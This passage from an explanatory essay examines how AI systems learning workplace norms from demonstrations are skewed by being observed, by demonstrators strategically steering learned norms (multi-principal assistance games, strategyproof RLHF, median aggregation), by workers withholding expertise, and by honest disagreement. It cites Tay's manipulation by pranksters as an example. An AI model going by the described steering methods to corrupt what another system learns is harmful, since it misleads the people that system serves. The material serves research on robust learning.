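| Being observed or studied, mostly health research (McCambridge and colleagues) | 1.21 | 0.19 | 64% |
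| Helpful behaviour outside the laboratory (Bradley and colleagues) | 1.3 | 0.28 | 66% |
| Helpful behaviour, all studies (Bradley and colleagues) | 1.7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Hand cleaning, physicians (Wu and colleagues) | 1.6 | 0.45 | 70% |
| Hand cleaning, all staff (Wu and colleagues) | 3.0 | 1.09 | 82% |
| Helpful behaviour, someone present only to watch (Bradley and colleagues) | 3.9 | 1.36 | 85% |
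| Hand cleaning, nurses (Wu and colleagues) | 4.5 | 1.50 | 87% |

A developer who took a correction from this table could choose almost any value from zero to 27 percentage points. The invented 85% is realistic for an easy norm when someone is standing nearby, but it would be high for most other situations.

### Whether a machine counts as an audience

Nearly all these estimates involve human observers. In the office kitchen, a sensor monitors the worker, and people seem to care less about how a machine evaluates them.

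*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) describes two experiments with 848 people in which lying earned money. Participants tossed coins and reported their results either to a person, by video call or chat, or to an automated system. According to Cohn's account for the University of Michigan School of Information, 9% cheated when reporting to a person and 22% when reporting to a bot. Giving the machine human features made no difference. On the table's scale, reporting to a person rather than a machine added about 1.05 to the value of honesty.

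The people whose first reports looked dishonest also preferred to deal with a machine when they had a choice. This could affect who ends up in a data set. For instance, a learner that records only a shop's self-service tills might get data from a less honest group of customers than one that also records the staffed tills.

However, the experiments tested whether people would lie *to* a machine, which is different from breaking a rule in front of one. The bot relied entirely on participants' reports of how the coins had landed, whereas a sensor on a coffee machine detects whether someone cleans it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot or digital avatar than when they were alone. This happened when the machine signalled that it was aware of the situation, even though it couldn't intervene.

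*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* also provides some indirect evidence from a hospital. An intensive care unit in São Paulo had an electronic system that detected both opportunities to clean hands and whether staff took them. When human observers were present, they recorded compliance of 56% in one phase and 65% in another, and the system recorded 51% and 71%. When the system was counting alone, it recorded 40%. The two methods had roughly agreed, so a difference in how they counted probably doesn't explain the whole drop. However, the period without human observers also included nights, when staff may behave differently.

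The staff in São Paulo evidently didn't treat the electronic counter as they treated a person. The counter may still have had some effect, but nobody measured compliance without it.

Cameras probably fall in between, because people may expect someone to look at the footage. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies with 2,586 participants. On average, 48% of participants noticed the camera, 19% had concerns about it and 15% said they had changed their behaviour. These averages come from different sets of studies, and the last is based on self-reports in nine studies. Some people may not have realised they had changed, or may not have wanted to admit it. The few studies that measured behaviour directly had conflicting results.

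If the 15% estimate is right, a camera could raise the office cleaning rate from 60% to at most 75%, which is below the 85% in the example. That maximum assumes that everyone who changed their behavior would otherwise have walked off.

When an AI learns from workplace data, the wording of the announcement could therefore affect workers' behavior a good deal. Workers have little reason to worry about looking bad if they read that only an algorithm will process the sensor's records, but they have more reason if they think their manager may read them, even if no manager ever does.

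### Whether the effect fades

When a human auditor leaves, the effect disappears quickly. Rahe and colleagues found that hand cleaning returned to its earlier level immediately, and Vaisman and colleagues found no effect beyond the first hour. But people who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept behaving as if they were still training it. The tasks were very different, but this difference is slight evidence against the idea that those people had changed their choices only because they felt watched.

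Because a sensor stays in place, a developer also needs to know whether people get used to it. Research on cameras suggests that they do. Six of the studies that Herath and colleagues reviewed reported that people became more comfortable or reacted less the longer they were on camera, but all six relied on self-reports.

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, installed a smart radiator valve in 10 households, with 18 participants, for seven weeks. Whenever someone changed the temperature, the system used that choice and the current price of energy to update its estimate of how warm they wanted the room at each price. Most participants seemed to understand that it was learning from their adjustments, which they made more than once a day on average.

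Several of them still didn't have this in mind when they turned the heating up or down. One said, "I haven't really thought about that." Another said that you can be "in the moment" and not register that the change will apply later. By the time of these interviews, about three weeks in, the participants had received training and weekly calls from the researchers. People who buy such a device in a shop and get no calls probably think even less about its learning.

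Although heating a room involves no obvious norm and nobody to impress, the study shows that people can know that a machine learns from them and still act without considering it. The wording on the screen may have contributed. The button that confirmed a new temperature read "Save", whereas an earlier system had used "Save & Learn", which McAreavey and colleagues thought might have served as a reminder. The study doesn't show that awareness faded, because they didn't measure how often people had thought about the learning at the start.

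The effect of being watched may grow at the start of an observation before it shrinks. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* limited secret observation on hospital wards to 15 minutes at a time, because earlier work had found that hand cleaning tends to increase after observers have been there for about that long. Presumably staff need time to notice a stranger and tell each other.

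A learner that pools a long recording will mix these periods. Suppose that 85% of workers clean the coffee machine in the first month after the announcement, and 60% in each of the next five as they forget about the AI (invented figures, with equal numbers of coffees each month). The average is 64%, and the learner estimates $w$ as 1.58 instead of the correct 1.41. This error is much smaller than the error from the first month alone, but monthly reminder emails could make it large again.

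### How visibility changes the ranking of norms

So far the office has had one norm. With several, being watched can also change which of them appears to matter most.

Suppose the office AI also learns whether people wipe up milk they spill in the fridge. Anyone in the kitchen can see who leaves the coffee machine dirty, but nobody can tell who spilled the milk once the fridge door is shut. Suppose each job takes 1 unit of effort, and 60% of workers do each one when they think nobody is watching. After the announcement, the share who clean the coffee machine rises to 85%, while the share who wipe up the milk stays at 60%. (The figures are invented.) The learner gives the clean coffee machine a weight of 2.73 and the clean fridge a weight of 1.41, although the workers care equally about both.

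The difference matters when a worker has time to follow only one of the two norms. The workers' real values imply even odds between the two jobs, but the learned weights imply odds of 3.8 to 1 in favor of the coffee machine. A kitchen robot that followed those weights would polish the coffee machine and let the milk go sour.

Write $w_v$ and $k_v$ for the true weight of the visible norm and the effect of being watched on it, and $w_h$ and $k_h$ for the hidden one. The learner's estimate of the gap between the norms is

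$$(w_v - w_h) + (k_v - k_h)$$

If being watched affected both equally, the last bracket would be zero and the learner would get the gap right, despite overestimating both weights. The error in the gap comes from uneven visibility. With $k_v = 1.33$ and $k_h = 0$, the learner would rank even a hidden norm with a weight of 2.39, which 80% of workers follow when unwatched, below the coffee machine.

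In the hospital that Srigley and colleagues studied, use of hand hygiene dispensers rose about threefold in hallways where the auditor was visible, but didn't change significantly inside patients' rooms. An AI that learned from the audited periods might conclude that clean hands matter more in hallways than in patients' rooms.

The results from Taiwan show that observation can also change a comparison between groups. Open observers recorded 84% compliance among nurses and 68% among physicians, while secret observers recorded 54% and 57%. The physicians' small lead under secret observation could be chance, but the nurses' 16-point lead disappeared. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies relied on open observation when they concluded that physicians were worse at cleaning their hands. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so part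 of the difference may come from nurses responding more strongly to colleagues from their own profession. But another study that Wu and colleagues cite also found a larger effect among nurses, at 41 points compared with 19 for physicians.

The rankings of particular rules changed in Taiwan too. Under open observation, staff cleaned their hands 72% of the time before touching a patient and 55% after touching the patient's surroundings. Under secret observation, the figures were 47% and 54%. The rule about surroundings had only 56 matched pairs, and the effect of observation did not differ significantly between types of rule (p = 0.13). The reversal is therefore only weak evidence that the ranking of norms can flip in practice.

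People may also improve only the part of an act that the observer is recording. In the German study, a student recorded whether staff disinfected their hands when they should, and staff did so more often when observed. But they used about the same amount of disinfectant, 2.91 ml on observation mornings and 2.81 ml on others. This was already close to the recommended 3 ml, so there was little to improve. Even so, one would expect a different result from teachers, who tend to exaggerate the act itself. In this unit, the observer's presence would mislead a learner that inferred the strength of a norm from how often people followed it, but would barely affect one that looked at how thoroughly they did so.

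### Shortcuts that nobody takes on camera

Being watched can also make people stop doing things that are acceptable. Suppose everyone in the office agrees that you needn't clean the coffee machine when others are queuing behind you, because the last person in the queue will do it. Someone who leaves without cleaning it has to trust that whoever sees the record will notice the queue and understand. Cleaning the machine needs no explanation, so a cautious worker may do it anyway and make the others wait.

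Nobody seems to have measured how often people hide justified shortcuts like this, but the effect on a learner is easy to calculate. Suppose the learner is comparing a strict rule, "always clean", with a flexible one, "clean unless there is a queue". It expects people to clean in front of a queue 90% of the time under the strict rule and 20% under the flexible one (these figures are also invented). Each time a worker cleans while others wait, the odds of the strict rule over the flexible one rise by a factor of 4.5, so five such cases raise them more than 1,800-fold. If the same workers had felt free to leave without cleaning and had done so, each would have raised the odds of the flexible rule by a factor of 8.

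The teachers in the park left out the gardeners' exception because none of them was a gardener, but the workers here meet their own exception every day and conceal it. Subtracting an average observer effect from the data wouldn't recover the exception, because the correction would lower the estimated odds of cleaning by the same factor whether or not anyone was waiting. The AI would still infer that a queue makes no difference, and would keep reminding people to clean the machine while their colleagues waited for coffee.

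## Demonstrators who steer the learned norm toward their own interests

A worker who doesn't want reminders about the coffee machine can leave it dirty while the AI is learning, so that the AI picks up a laxer norm. Unlike a teacher, who wants the learner to end up with the right idea, this worker wants the AI to reach a particular conclusion whether or not it is true.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human and the robot share a reward, so the human has no reason to steer. But a norm belongs to a group, and an AI that learns one usually has to serve people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the game to this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where a "principal" is a person on whose behalf the robot acts. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it further in a second paper with the same title.

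Each of $N$ people demonstrates a path $\tau_i$. The learner turns all the paths into behaviour of its own, $g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N)$, and tries to maximise the sum of everybody's rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward $R_i$, and so chooses

$$\tau_i^* \in \arg\max_{\tau_i} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))]$$

where $\tau_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's demonstrations. The robot maximises a sum and each person maximises one term of it, which is enough to make exaggeration pay.

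### Pulling on an average

Suppose a full carton in the office fridge holds enough milk for 10 cups of coffee. Five colleagues each open a full carton, and the AI records how many cups' worth each leaves for the others. The amounts they honestly think are right to leave are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The AI takes the average, 5, as the norm for everyone.

The fifth colleague would like the norm to be 8. The other four amounts add up to 17, so this person would have to leave $5 \times 8 - 17 = 23$ cups' worth to bring the average to 8, but the carton holds only 10. Leaving all 10 would raise the average to 5.4.

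Fickinger and colleagues show that a large family of IRL methods has the same weakness. *Feature-matching* methods describe a path by its features $\phi(\tau)$, such as the milk left or the steps taken, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(\tau)^\top\omega$. One common version applies the noisy-choice formula to whole paths and looks for the weights $\omega$ that make the demonstrations most likely. The logarithm of that likelihood is

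$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)^\top \omega \;-\; N \ln Z(\omega)$$

where $Z(\omega)$ adds up $\exp(\phi(\tau)^\top\omega)$ over all the possible paths. At its peak the slope is zero, which happens when

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[\phi(\tau)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)$$

So the learned reward function predicts behaviour whose features match the average of the demonstrations. (The same property explains why $w = 2.73$ reproduced the 85% cleaning rate exactly.) Somebody who knows what the others demonstrated can work backwards and pick the path whose features come closest to

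$$N\,\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid \omega_i] - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

where $\omega_i$ are that person's true weights. With one feature, milk left, this is the 23 from the carton. Computer scientists sometimes hope that a system will be safe because manipulating it takes too much computation. That hope fails here, since Fickinger and colleagues' program finds the best misleading path quickly.

They tried the program on a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and two simulated people. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. If the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by taking their own favourite path, but if the first cared only about the third feature, the second did better with a path they would never have taken for its own sake. So whether someone exaggerates can depend on what the other demonstrators care about.

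The program knew the other person's path and how the learner worked. Office workers know neither, so their steering is likely to be less precise, and some of it will probably fail.

### What voting theory rules out

A learner that turns many people's demonstrations into one course of action does much the same job as an election, so Fickinger and colleagues apply a result about voting. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, concerns voting rules under which three or more options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the result, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely. Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance.

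A learning method is *straightforward* if each person has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. By Gibbard's result, every straightforward method either restricts the outcome to two possibilities, lets a single person choose from a menu, or is a random mixture of such methods. For example, the AI could pick one of the five colleagues at random and adopt their norm. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, but the office might end up with a norm of 2 or a norm of 8, and the other four people's demonstrations would have no effect.

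The theorem means that no cleverer way of combining demonstrations will remove the incentive to steer in every case. To do that, a developer has to change either what demonstrators lose by giving a false demonstration or what sort of preferences they can have. The theorem doesn't imply that people will steer, or that they could do much damage if they did.

### Having to live with the demonstration

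In an election, an insincere vote costs the voter nothing apart from its effect on the result. A demonstration can cost a good deal more, because the person who leaves all the milk for others drinks black coffee that day. Fickinger and colleagues add this to what each person maximises:

$$\beta\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,[R_i(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i}))]$$

This $\beta$ measures how much people care about the direct consequences of their own demonstration compared with what the AI does afterwards. It is not the reliability parameter of the noisy-choice model.

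Return to the fifth colleague, whose ideal is 8. Suppose this person dislikes departing from 8 in their own conduct and dislikes a norm that departs from 8 twice as much. If $x$ is what they leave and $m$ is the resulting average, they minimise

$$(x - 8)^2 + 2\,(m - 8)^2, \qquad m = \frac{17 + x}{5}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $27x = 246$, so they leave about 9.1 and the average becomes about 5.2. Without the first term they would have left all 10.

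That result depends heavily on the weight of 2. If the weight rises to about 3.9, the colleague leaves the whole carton even with the first term included. The weight can be read as the length of time the norm will apply divided by the length of time the AI records. On that reading, a colleague who treats every day alike will exaggerate as far as the carton allows if one month of recording sets a norm for four months. Fickinger and colleagues make the general point that people give more weight to their own conduct when they give more demonstrations, and less when the AI will act on those demonstrations more often. Exaggeration is therefore worst when a short recording trains an AI that will run for years.

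If $\beta$ is high enough, exaggeration stops altogether. Suppose people make a single choice among options worth whole numbers of points, from 0 to $M$. A person who demonstrates anything but a favourite option loses at least 1 point, and that loss is multiplied by $\beta$. A better decision by the AI can gain them at most $M$ points, so lying never benefits them if $\beta$ is larger than $M$. Fickinger and colleagues call arrangements like this "collegial", and prove that every learning method is then straightforward. For a task with many steps, $M$ has to cover everything the AI's whole path could be worth, so the requirement gets harder to meet as tasks get longer.

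A smaller $\beta$ still reduces manipulation. Suppose three voters choose among three options, and each voter's values for the options add up to 1. One voter values them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, settled by a random draw, with an expected value of 0.33. Voting for the second option instead makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter gains 0.07 by lying. But if the voter must also live with the option they voted for, and that counts as much as the result ($\beta = 1$), they lose 0.1 by voting for the second option, which outweighs the gain. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, across all possible sets of values, a third are open to this sort of manipulation when only the result counts and a ninth when $\beta = 1$.

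In their grid, the strategic demonstrator became honest once $\beta$ passed about 100, and the total reward for the two people rose significantly. This value isn't a general threshold, because the program weighed reward against a squared distance between features, and the scale of that distance is arbitrary.

Demonstrations collected in real situations are safer than staged ones. Colleagues who act out their milk habits for a camera, with a carton nobody will drink from, lose nothing by leaving all 10. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. In less than a day, pranksters got it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

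They are probably right about Tay, but the kind of consequence the developer relies on matters. Going without milk results from the demonstration itself, whereas embarrassment on a work account results from being seen, so it would limit steering by introducing the observer effect described in the last section.

Even honest demonstrations can omit preferences the AI needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each honestly demonstrates their favourite, which is worth 0.6 in total to the pair. The middle option is worth 0.8, but the AI never sees anybody choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also propose a robot that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which leads people to reveal their second and third preferences in turn.

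### One assistant each

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that steering persists even when everyone has a personal AI that serves only them, if those AIs deal with each other. In one of their examples, two firms use learning agents to decide how much to produce. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the true cost is 1/2 for both.

When both tell the truth, each firm earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8, its agent produces too much, the other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the second firm can do the same. They settle on claiming 2/5 each and earn 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest.

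These firms type in a number, but a demonstration could serve the same purpose. A person whose assistant will haggle for them has some reason to act more stubbornly than they feel while it is learning. The assistant would then learn a bargaining norm that is too tough, even though nobody else influenced it.

### What a median protects against

The learner can stop the fifth colleague from steering the norm simply by taking the median of the five demonstrations instead of the average. The norm is then 5 whether this person leaves 8, 9.1 or 10. They could move it only by leaving less than 5, which would take it further from what they want.

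This avoids Gibbard's theorem by requiring *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences about milk may not be single-peaked. Suppose the fifth colleague thinks a carton should be either well stocked or nearly empty, because somebody replaces a nearly empty carton and nobody replaces a half-full one. This person most wants 8 but prefers 4 to 5, and can bring the median down to 4 by leaving 2. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that real reward functions usually have a single peak, so they rely instead on what people lose by lying.

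The table compares the two rules. (All the cases are invented.)

| What the colleagues show | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| The last exaggerates: 2, 4, 5, 6, 9.1 | 5.2 | 5 |
| The last leaves everything: 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.4 | 5 |
| The last refuses to take part: 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| The last three all show 8: 2, 4, 8, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 8 |

The median does worse than the average in the bottom row. With single-peaked preferences, no group can move the median in a way that benefits every member, because somebody whose ideal is 5 or lower has to join in and ends up with a norm they like less. But people also join in for other reasons, and a group that controls the middle of the data can move the median wherever it likes, although it can't move it at all before then. If the fifth colleague is the manager and asks two others to set a good example, the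 median moves from 5 to 8, while the average moves only to 6.

Steering shifts an average more gradually, and a larger group limits the shift when people act separately. Among 100 colleagues with a similar spread of ideals, a person who wants 8 and has the same priorities as before would leave only about 8.06, since one demonstration hardly affects the result. If 20 of the 100 share that ideal and agree on what to leave, each again leaves 9.1, and the average returns to 5.2.

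One person who gives many demonstrations can influence the learned norm as much as several people who give one each. Tay's pranksters sent a great many extreme messages. If the AI records the fifth colleague's carton five times and everyone else's once, the median of all nine recordings is 8, the fifth colleague's own figure. The learner can fix this by taking one figure per person and then the median of those, as long as it can tell people apart.

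The median also has costs when everybody is honest:

- It ignores how far people are from the middle. If three colleagues want 2 and two want 8, the median is 2. It would still be 2 if those two wanted 3, or 10. The average, 4.4, at least registers them.
- It wastes data. In a large sample with bell-shaped noise, a median needs about 57% more demonstrations than an average to be equally precise.
- It answers a different question. Someone working out how much milk to order needs to know the total that people use, and the average gives that directly.

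The median also offers no protection against a change that everybody shares. If knowing about the AI makes each colleague leave one more cup's worth, the median rises by one, just as the average does. For yes-or-no behaviour, the median discards nearly all the information, because the median worker cleans the coffee machine whether the rate is 60% or 85%.

Taking the median can also fail when the robot has to learn several norms at once. Suppose the kitchen robot has an hour a day to work, and three workers each care about only one thing: a clean coffee machine, a clean fridge or a clean floor. Two of the three workers give each job zero weight, so the median weight on every job is zero, and the robot would act as if the staff didn't care what it did.

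### Strategyproof learning from feedback

Most recent work on steering concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Labellers compare two outputs and say which is better, and the AI learns a reward function from their answers. A false comparison is even easier to give than a staged demonstration, because the labeller doesn't have to perform the task or live with the output.

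In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who want the trained system to suit themselves. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can ever do better by answering dishonestly. They show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of the two, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the proof, this labeller disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Because no other labeller's answers counteract the pretence, it can change what the whole system does.

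Requiring complete strategyproofness is hardly better. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. For five labellers the limit is 20%, even with unlimited data. As in the milk example, this is because a fully strategyproof method has to obey one person or restrict itself to two outcomes.

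Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for a better result. It estimates a separate reward function for each labeller, with a margin of error around each one. It then takes the median of every feature's weight across labellers, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic medians those margins allow. They call it the *pessimistic median*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most that labeller $i$ can gain by lying is about

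$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeller makes, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the comparisons leave some kinds of behaviour poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

The price shows up in the guarantee on the system's performance. Its shortfall from the best possible average welfare is at most about

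$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ reflects how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To double the number of labellers without enlarging the second term, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in all. Ten labellers who agree about everything get a guarantee roughly ten times weaker than one labeller working alone, although there is nothing for them to fight over. These are upper limits on the shortfall, and the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

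Limiting what a liar can gain also requires broader data. Data about good behaviour is usually enough to judge how well a system will perform, but here the comparisons must also cover whatever bad behaviour a lie might bring about.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that norms may not satisfy. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the system must be able to adjust each feature independently. The kitchen robot can't do that, because spending more time on the fridge leaves less for the floor. The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as more labellers join. If 60% of people want 2 and 40% want 8, the median stays at 2 and the average at 4.4 however many people the developer asks.

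Kleine Buening and colleagues mention the alternative of paying people under rules that make honest answers the most profitable, but consider this impractical in many real applications. When the AI is learning norms, there is a further problem, because paying people changes the behaviour it is meant to learn from.

### Whether people really do this

All these models assume that people act in their own interest. The participants in Treiman and colleagues' experiments did not simply do that when they gave up money to train a fairer AI. The dictators in Frankfurt behaved more as the models assume, becoming less selfish when they stood to share a receiver's payoff.

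In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how people adapt to a learning algorithm. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed the results for 657. Participants had two five-minute listening sessions. Half believed the study was about what people in general like, and the other half expected personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest neither. The songs were random throughout, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

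People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked more on the player's other buttons.

Participants may have just been doing what the instructions hinted at. Cen and colleagues reply that nobody had mentioned the other buttons, and that people told only about listening time gave fewer likes than people told nothing. This is a fair answer for part of the result. However, a strategic listener should respond more to information about the algorithm when recommendations are at stake, and the researchers found no strong evidence of that. People with nothing to gain also changed how they used the like button. The researchers suggest that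 habit from real music services could explain this, but a wish to be helpful could too.

More importantly, most of these people seem to have wanted the algorithm to get their taste right. Someone who clicks "like" more often because the algorithm counts likes is communicating their taste better, which is closer to teaching than to steering. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their behaviour to how they think a learner works. It is weaker evidence that they would mislead a learner at other people's expense, because the participants couldn't affect anyone else's recommendations.

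In the survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported strategising on the platforms they use themselves. Some ignored things they liked because they feared seeing too much similar content, and others kept several accounts or browsed in private mode. A person who hides a guilty pleasure misleads the algorithm to get better results from it. An AI that treated such records as evidence of what people enjoy or approve of would be wrong about both.

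### Withholding

Withholding information from a learner is different from steering what it learns. Tangermann's *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements* reports that in 2026, workers in China said their bosses were telling them to document their work in detail so that AI agents could take over some of it. An open-source project that began as a joke turned a colleague's chat history into a manual of how they did their job. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* reports that staff at a media company in Shandong were dealing with an AI model of a colleague who had resigned and had agreed to its creation.

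Within a week of the project spreading, an "anti-distillation" tool appeared to counter it. ("Distillation" is the workers' term for extracting a person's skills into an AI.) According to Caixin Global, the tool rewrites a worker's documents as "correct but useless nonsense", while the worker keeps the real expertise in private. Another tool helps people hand over routine procedures and hold back the skills that would be hardest to replace. These workers feared much the same thing as the Meta employees whose keystrokes the company recorded. The anti-distillation tool drew more than 4 million views, which shows wide sympathy but not how many workers gave their employer a manual rewritten this way.

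Under Bayes' rule, a steered demonstration moves the learner's belief in the wrong direction, because it is much more likely under the wrong reward function than under the right one. An empty manual, by contrast, should leave the learner's belief roughly where it began, since an expert and a mediocre worker are about equally likely to produce one. A developer who checks how uncertain the AI still is would then have a chance of noticing that it has learned little.

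That protection disappears if the learner assumes it has seen everything important. A pedagogic learner would treat the missing judgement calls as the preschoolers treated the toy's hidden functions, and conclude that the job didn't involve any.

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models an extreme case in which the demonstrator and the learner are enemies. An attacker moves through a computer network towards a target, while a defender tries to work out what the target is and protect the network. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. The attacker does best by making its target as unclear as it can without giving up too much progress towards it. Workers who submit an empty manual aren't their employer's enemies, but they face a similar trade-off, because the boss will ask questions if the manual is too obviously empty.

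People who care about the norm itself have a reason not to withhold their behavior from the AI. If the fifth colleague hides their milk habits, the average falls from 5.0 to 4.3 and the median from 5 to 4.5, both further from the 8 they wanted. Withholding makes more sense for someone who objects to the AI existing, or whose knowledge is worth more while the AI lacks it.

### Honest disagreement

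A colleague who leaves 9.1 cups' worth of milk may believe that 9.1 is right. A single recording cannot distinguish this person from one who believes 8 is right but leaves more, either to steer the learned norm or to make the point clear by exaggerating.

The steering colleague and the honest believer in 9.1 behave differently when the others' average changes. With the same priorities as before, the steering colleague leaves 9.1 when the other four average 4.25, but would leave exactly 8 if they already averaged 8, because there would be nothing left to correct. The honest believer leaves 9.1 in both cases. A learner that only watches people in one setting may therefore never find out which type it is watching. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves something similar for two-player games in which nobody is trying to mislead anyone. A learner that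 watches a player respond to one fixed opponent can be unable to predict that player's response to a different opponent, however long it watches.

Discarding extreme demonstrations as likely manipulation penalises people for holding unusual views. The colleague who honestly wants 8 is as far from the average as the one who honestly wants 2.

Steering also makes disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose all five colleagues steer, each with the same priorities as the fifth. They settle on leaving 0.8, 3.6, 5, 6.4 and 9.2. The exaggerations cancel, so the average is still 5.0, but the spread is 40% wider than that of their real ideals. A developer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong, while one who looked at the spread might decide that the office was too divided to have a norm about milk.

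That might be true even of the honest figures, which range from 2 to 8. If an AI tells a new employee "we leave half the carton", it is describing what one in five colleagues believes.

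## Collecting demonstrations so that the change can be measured and corrected

The developer in the office has one inflated figure, 85%, and three causes that could each explain it. The developer might be able to tell these causes apart by recording people who have heard different things about the AI, but not by collecting more recordings of the same kind.

### Four groups

The developer assigns workers to four groups at random and records all of them with the same kind of sensor over the same weeks. Running the groups side by side guards against changes over time, like the Monday jumps in output at the Hawthorne factory. The groups differ only in what the developer tells them. (The cleaning rates are inventions, as before.)

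| Group | What the developer tells them | Share who clean | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Nothing about any recording for learning | 60% | |
| b | A sensor records the coffee machine, but not to train an AI | 72% | 0.54 |
| c | The recordings train an AI that other offices will use | 80% | 0.44 |
| d | The recordings train an AI that this office will use | 85% | 0.35 |

The log-odds is the logarithm of the share who clean divided by the share who don't. Effects add up on this scale in the noisy-choice model, so the steps sum to the $k$ of 1.33 from the original example:

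$$k = k_{\text{watch}} + k_{\text{teach}} + k_{\text{self}} = 0.54 + 0.44 + 0.35$$

The difference between groups a and b estimates the effect of being watched. Workers in group c also know that they are shaping an AI for other people, so the difference between b and c estimates the effect of teaching or of concern for those people, which the design can't separate. Workers in group d will have to live with the AI themselves, so the difference between c and d estimates the effect of self-interest.

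To forecast ordinary conduct, the developer has to subtract all three steps, which brings $w$ from 2.73 back to 1.41. A developer who wants the rule people would teach to benefit others might subtract only the 0.35 and keep a $w$ of 2.39.

Nobody seems to have run all four groups in one study. Treiman and colleagues' second experiment in 2023 had versions of groups a, c and d, but not b. Its controls knew they were in a study, so they fall somewhere between a and b. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* comes closer to isolating the change from a to b, and found a change of −0.38 when participants expected a researcher to review their choices. The nearest match for the change from c to d is Cen and colleagues' music player study, in which only half of the participants expected recommendations.

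A true group a is possible only outside the laboratory. The next section covers whether the developer may run one at all.

Measuring the steps also takes many workers. With 100 workers in each group, the 95% interval for the self-interest step would run from about −0.4 to 1.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting each step at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about 240 workers per group for the step from a to b, 450 for b to c and 900 for c to d. These figures assume one observation per worker. Recording the same workers many times helps much less than recruiting new ones, because a worker who cleaned yesterday will probably clean today.

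### What the steps assume

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that each message changes only one thing. Workers in group c may imagine engineers looking through the recordings, which would make them feel more watched and make the teaching step too large. It helps if the notices for groups b, c and d have the same length, placement and sensor picture, and differ only in their stated purpose.

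The calculation also assumes that the announcement doesn't change $\beta$. But the announcement could also produce the 85% if it only made workers choose more carefully, with a $\beta$ of 4.3. The developer can test this by putting the fiddlier machine, which takes 2 units of effort to clean, in some of the kitchens. If the announcement added 1.33 to the value of cleaning, 68% of the workers who know about the AI should clean it. If it only made them choose more carefully, about 7% should, because a careful worker with a $w$ of 1.41 usually won't clean a machine that takes 2 units of effort.

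An average can hide self-interested changes that cancel out. Suppose half of group d raise their cleaning rate from 80% to 95% because they want the AI to nag their colleagues, while the other half lower theirs to 65% because they dread being nagged. The group still cleans 80% of the time, so the step from c to d is zero even though everybody is steering the AI. To detect this, the developer would have to measure how much individual workers differ, which takes several recordings of each.

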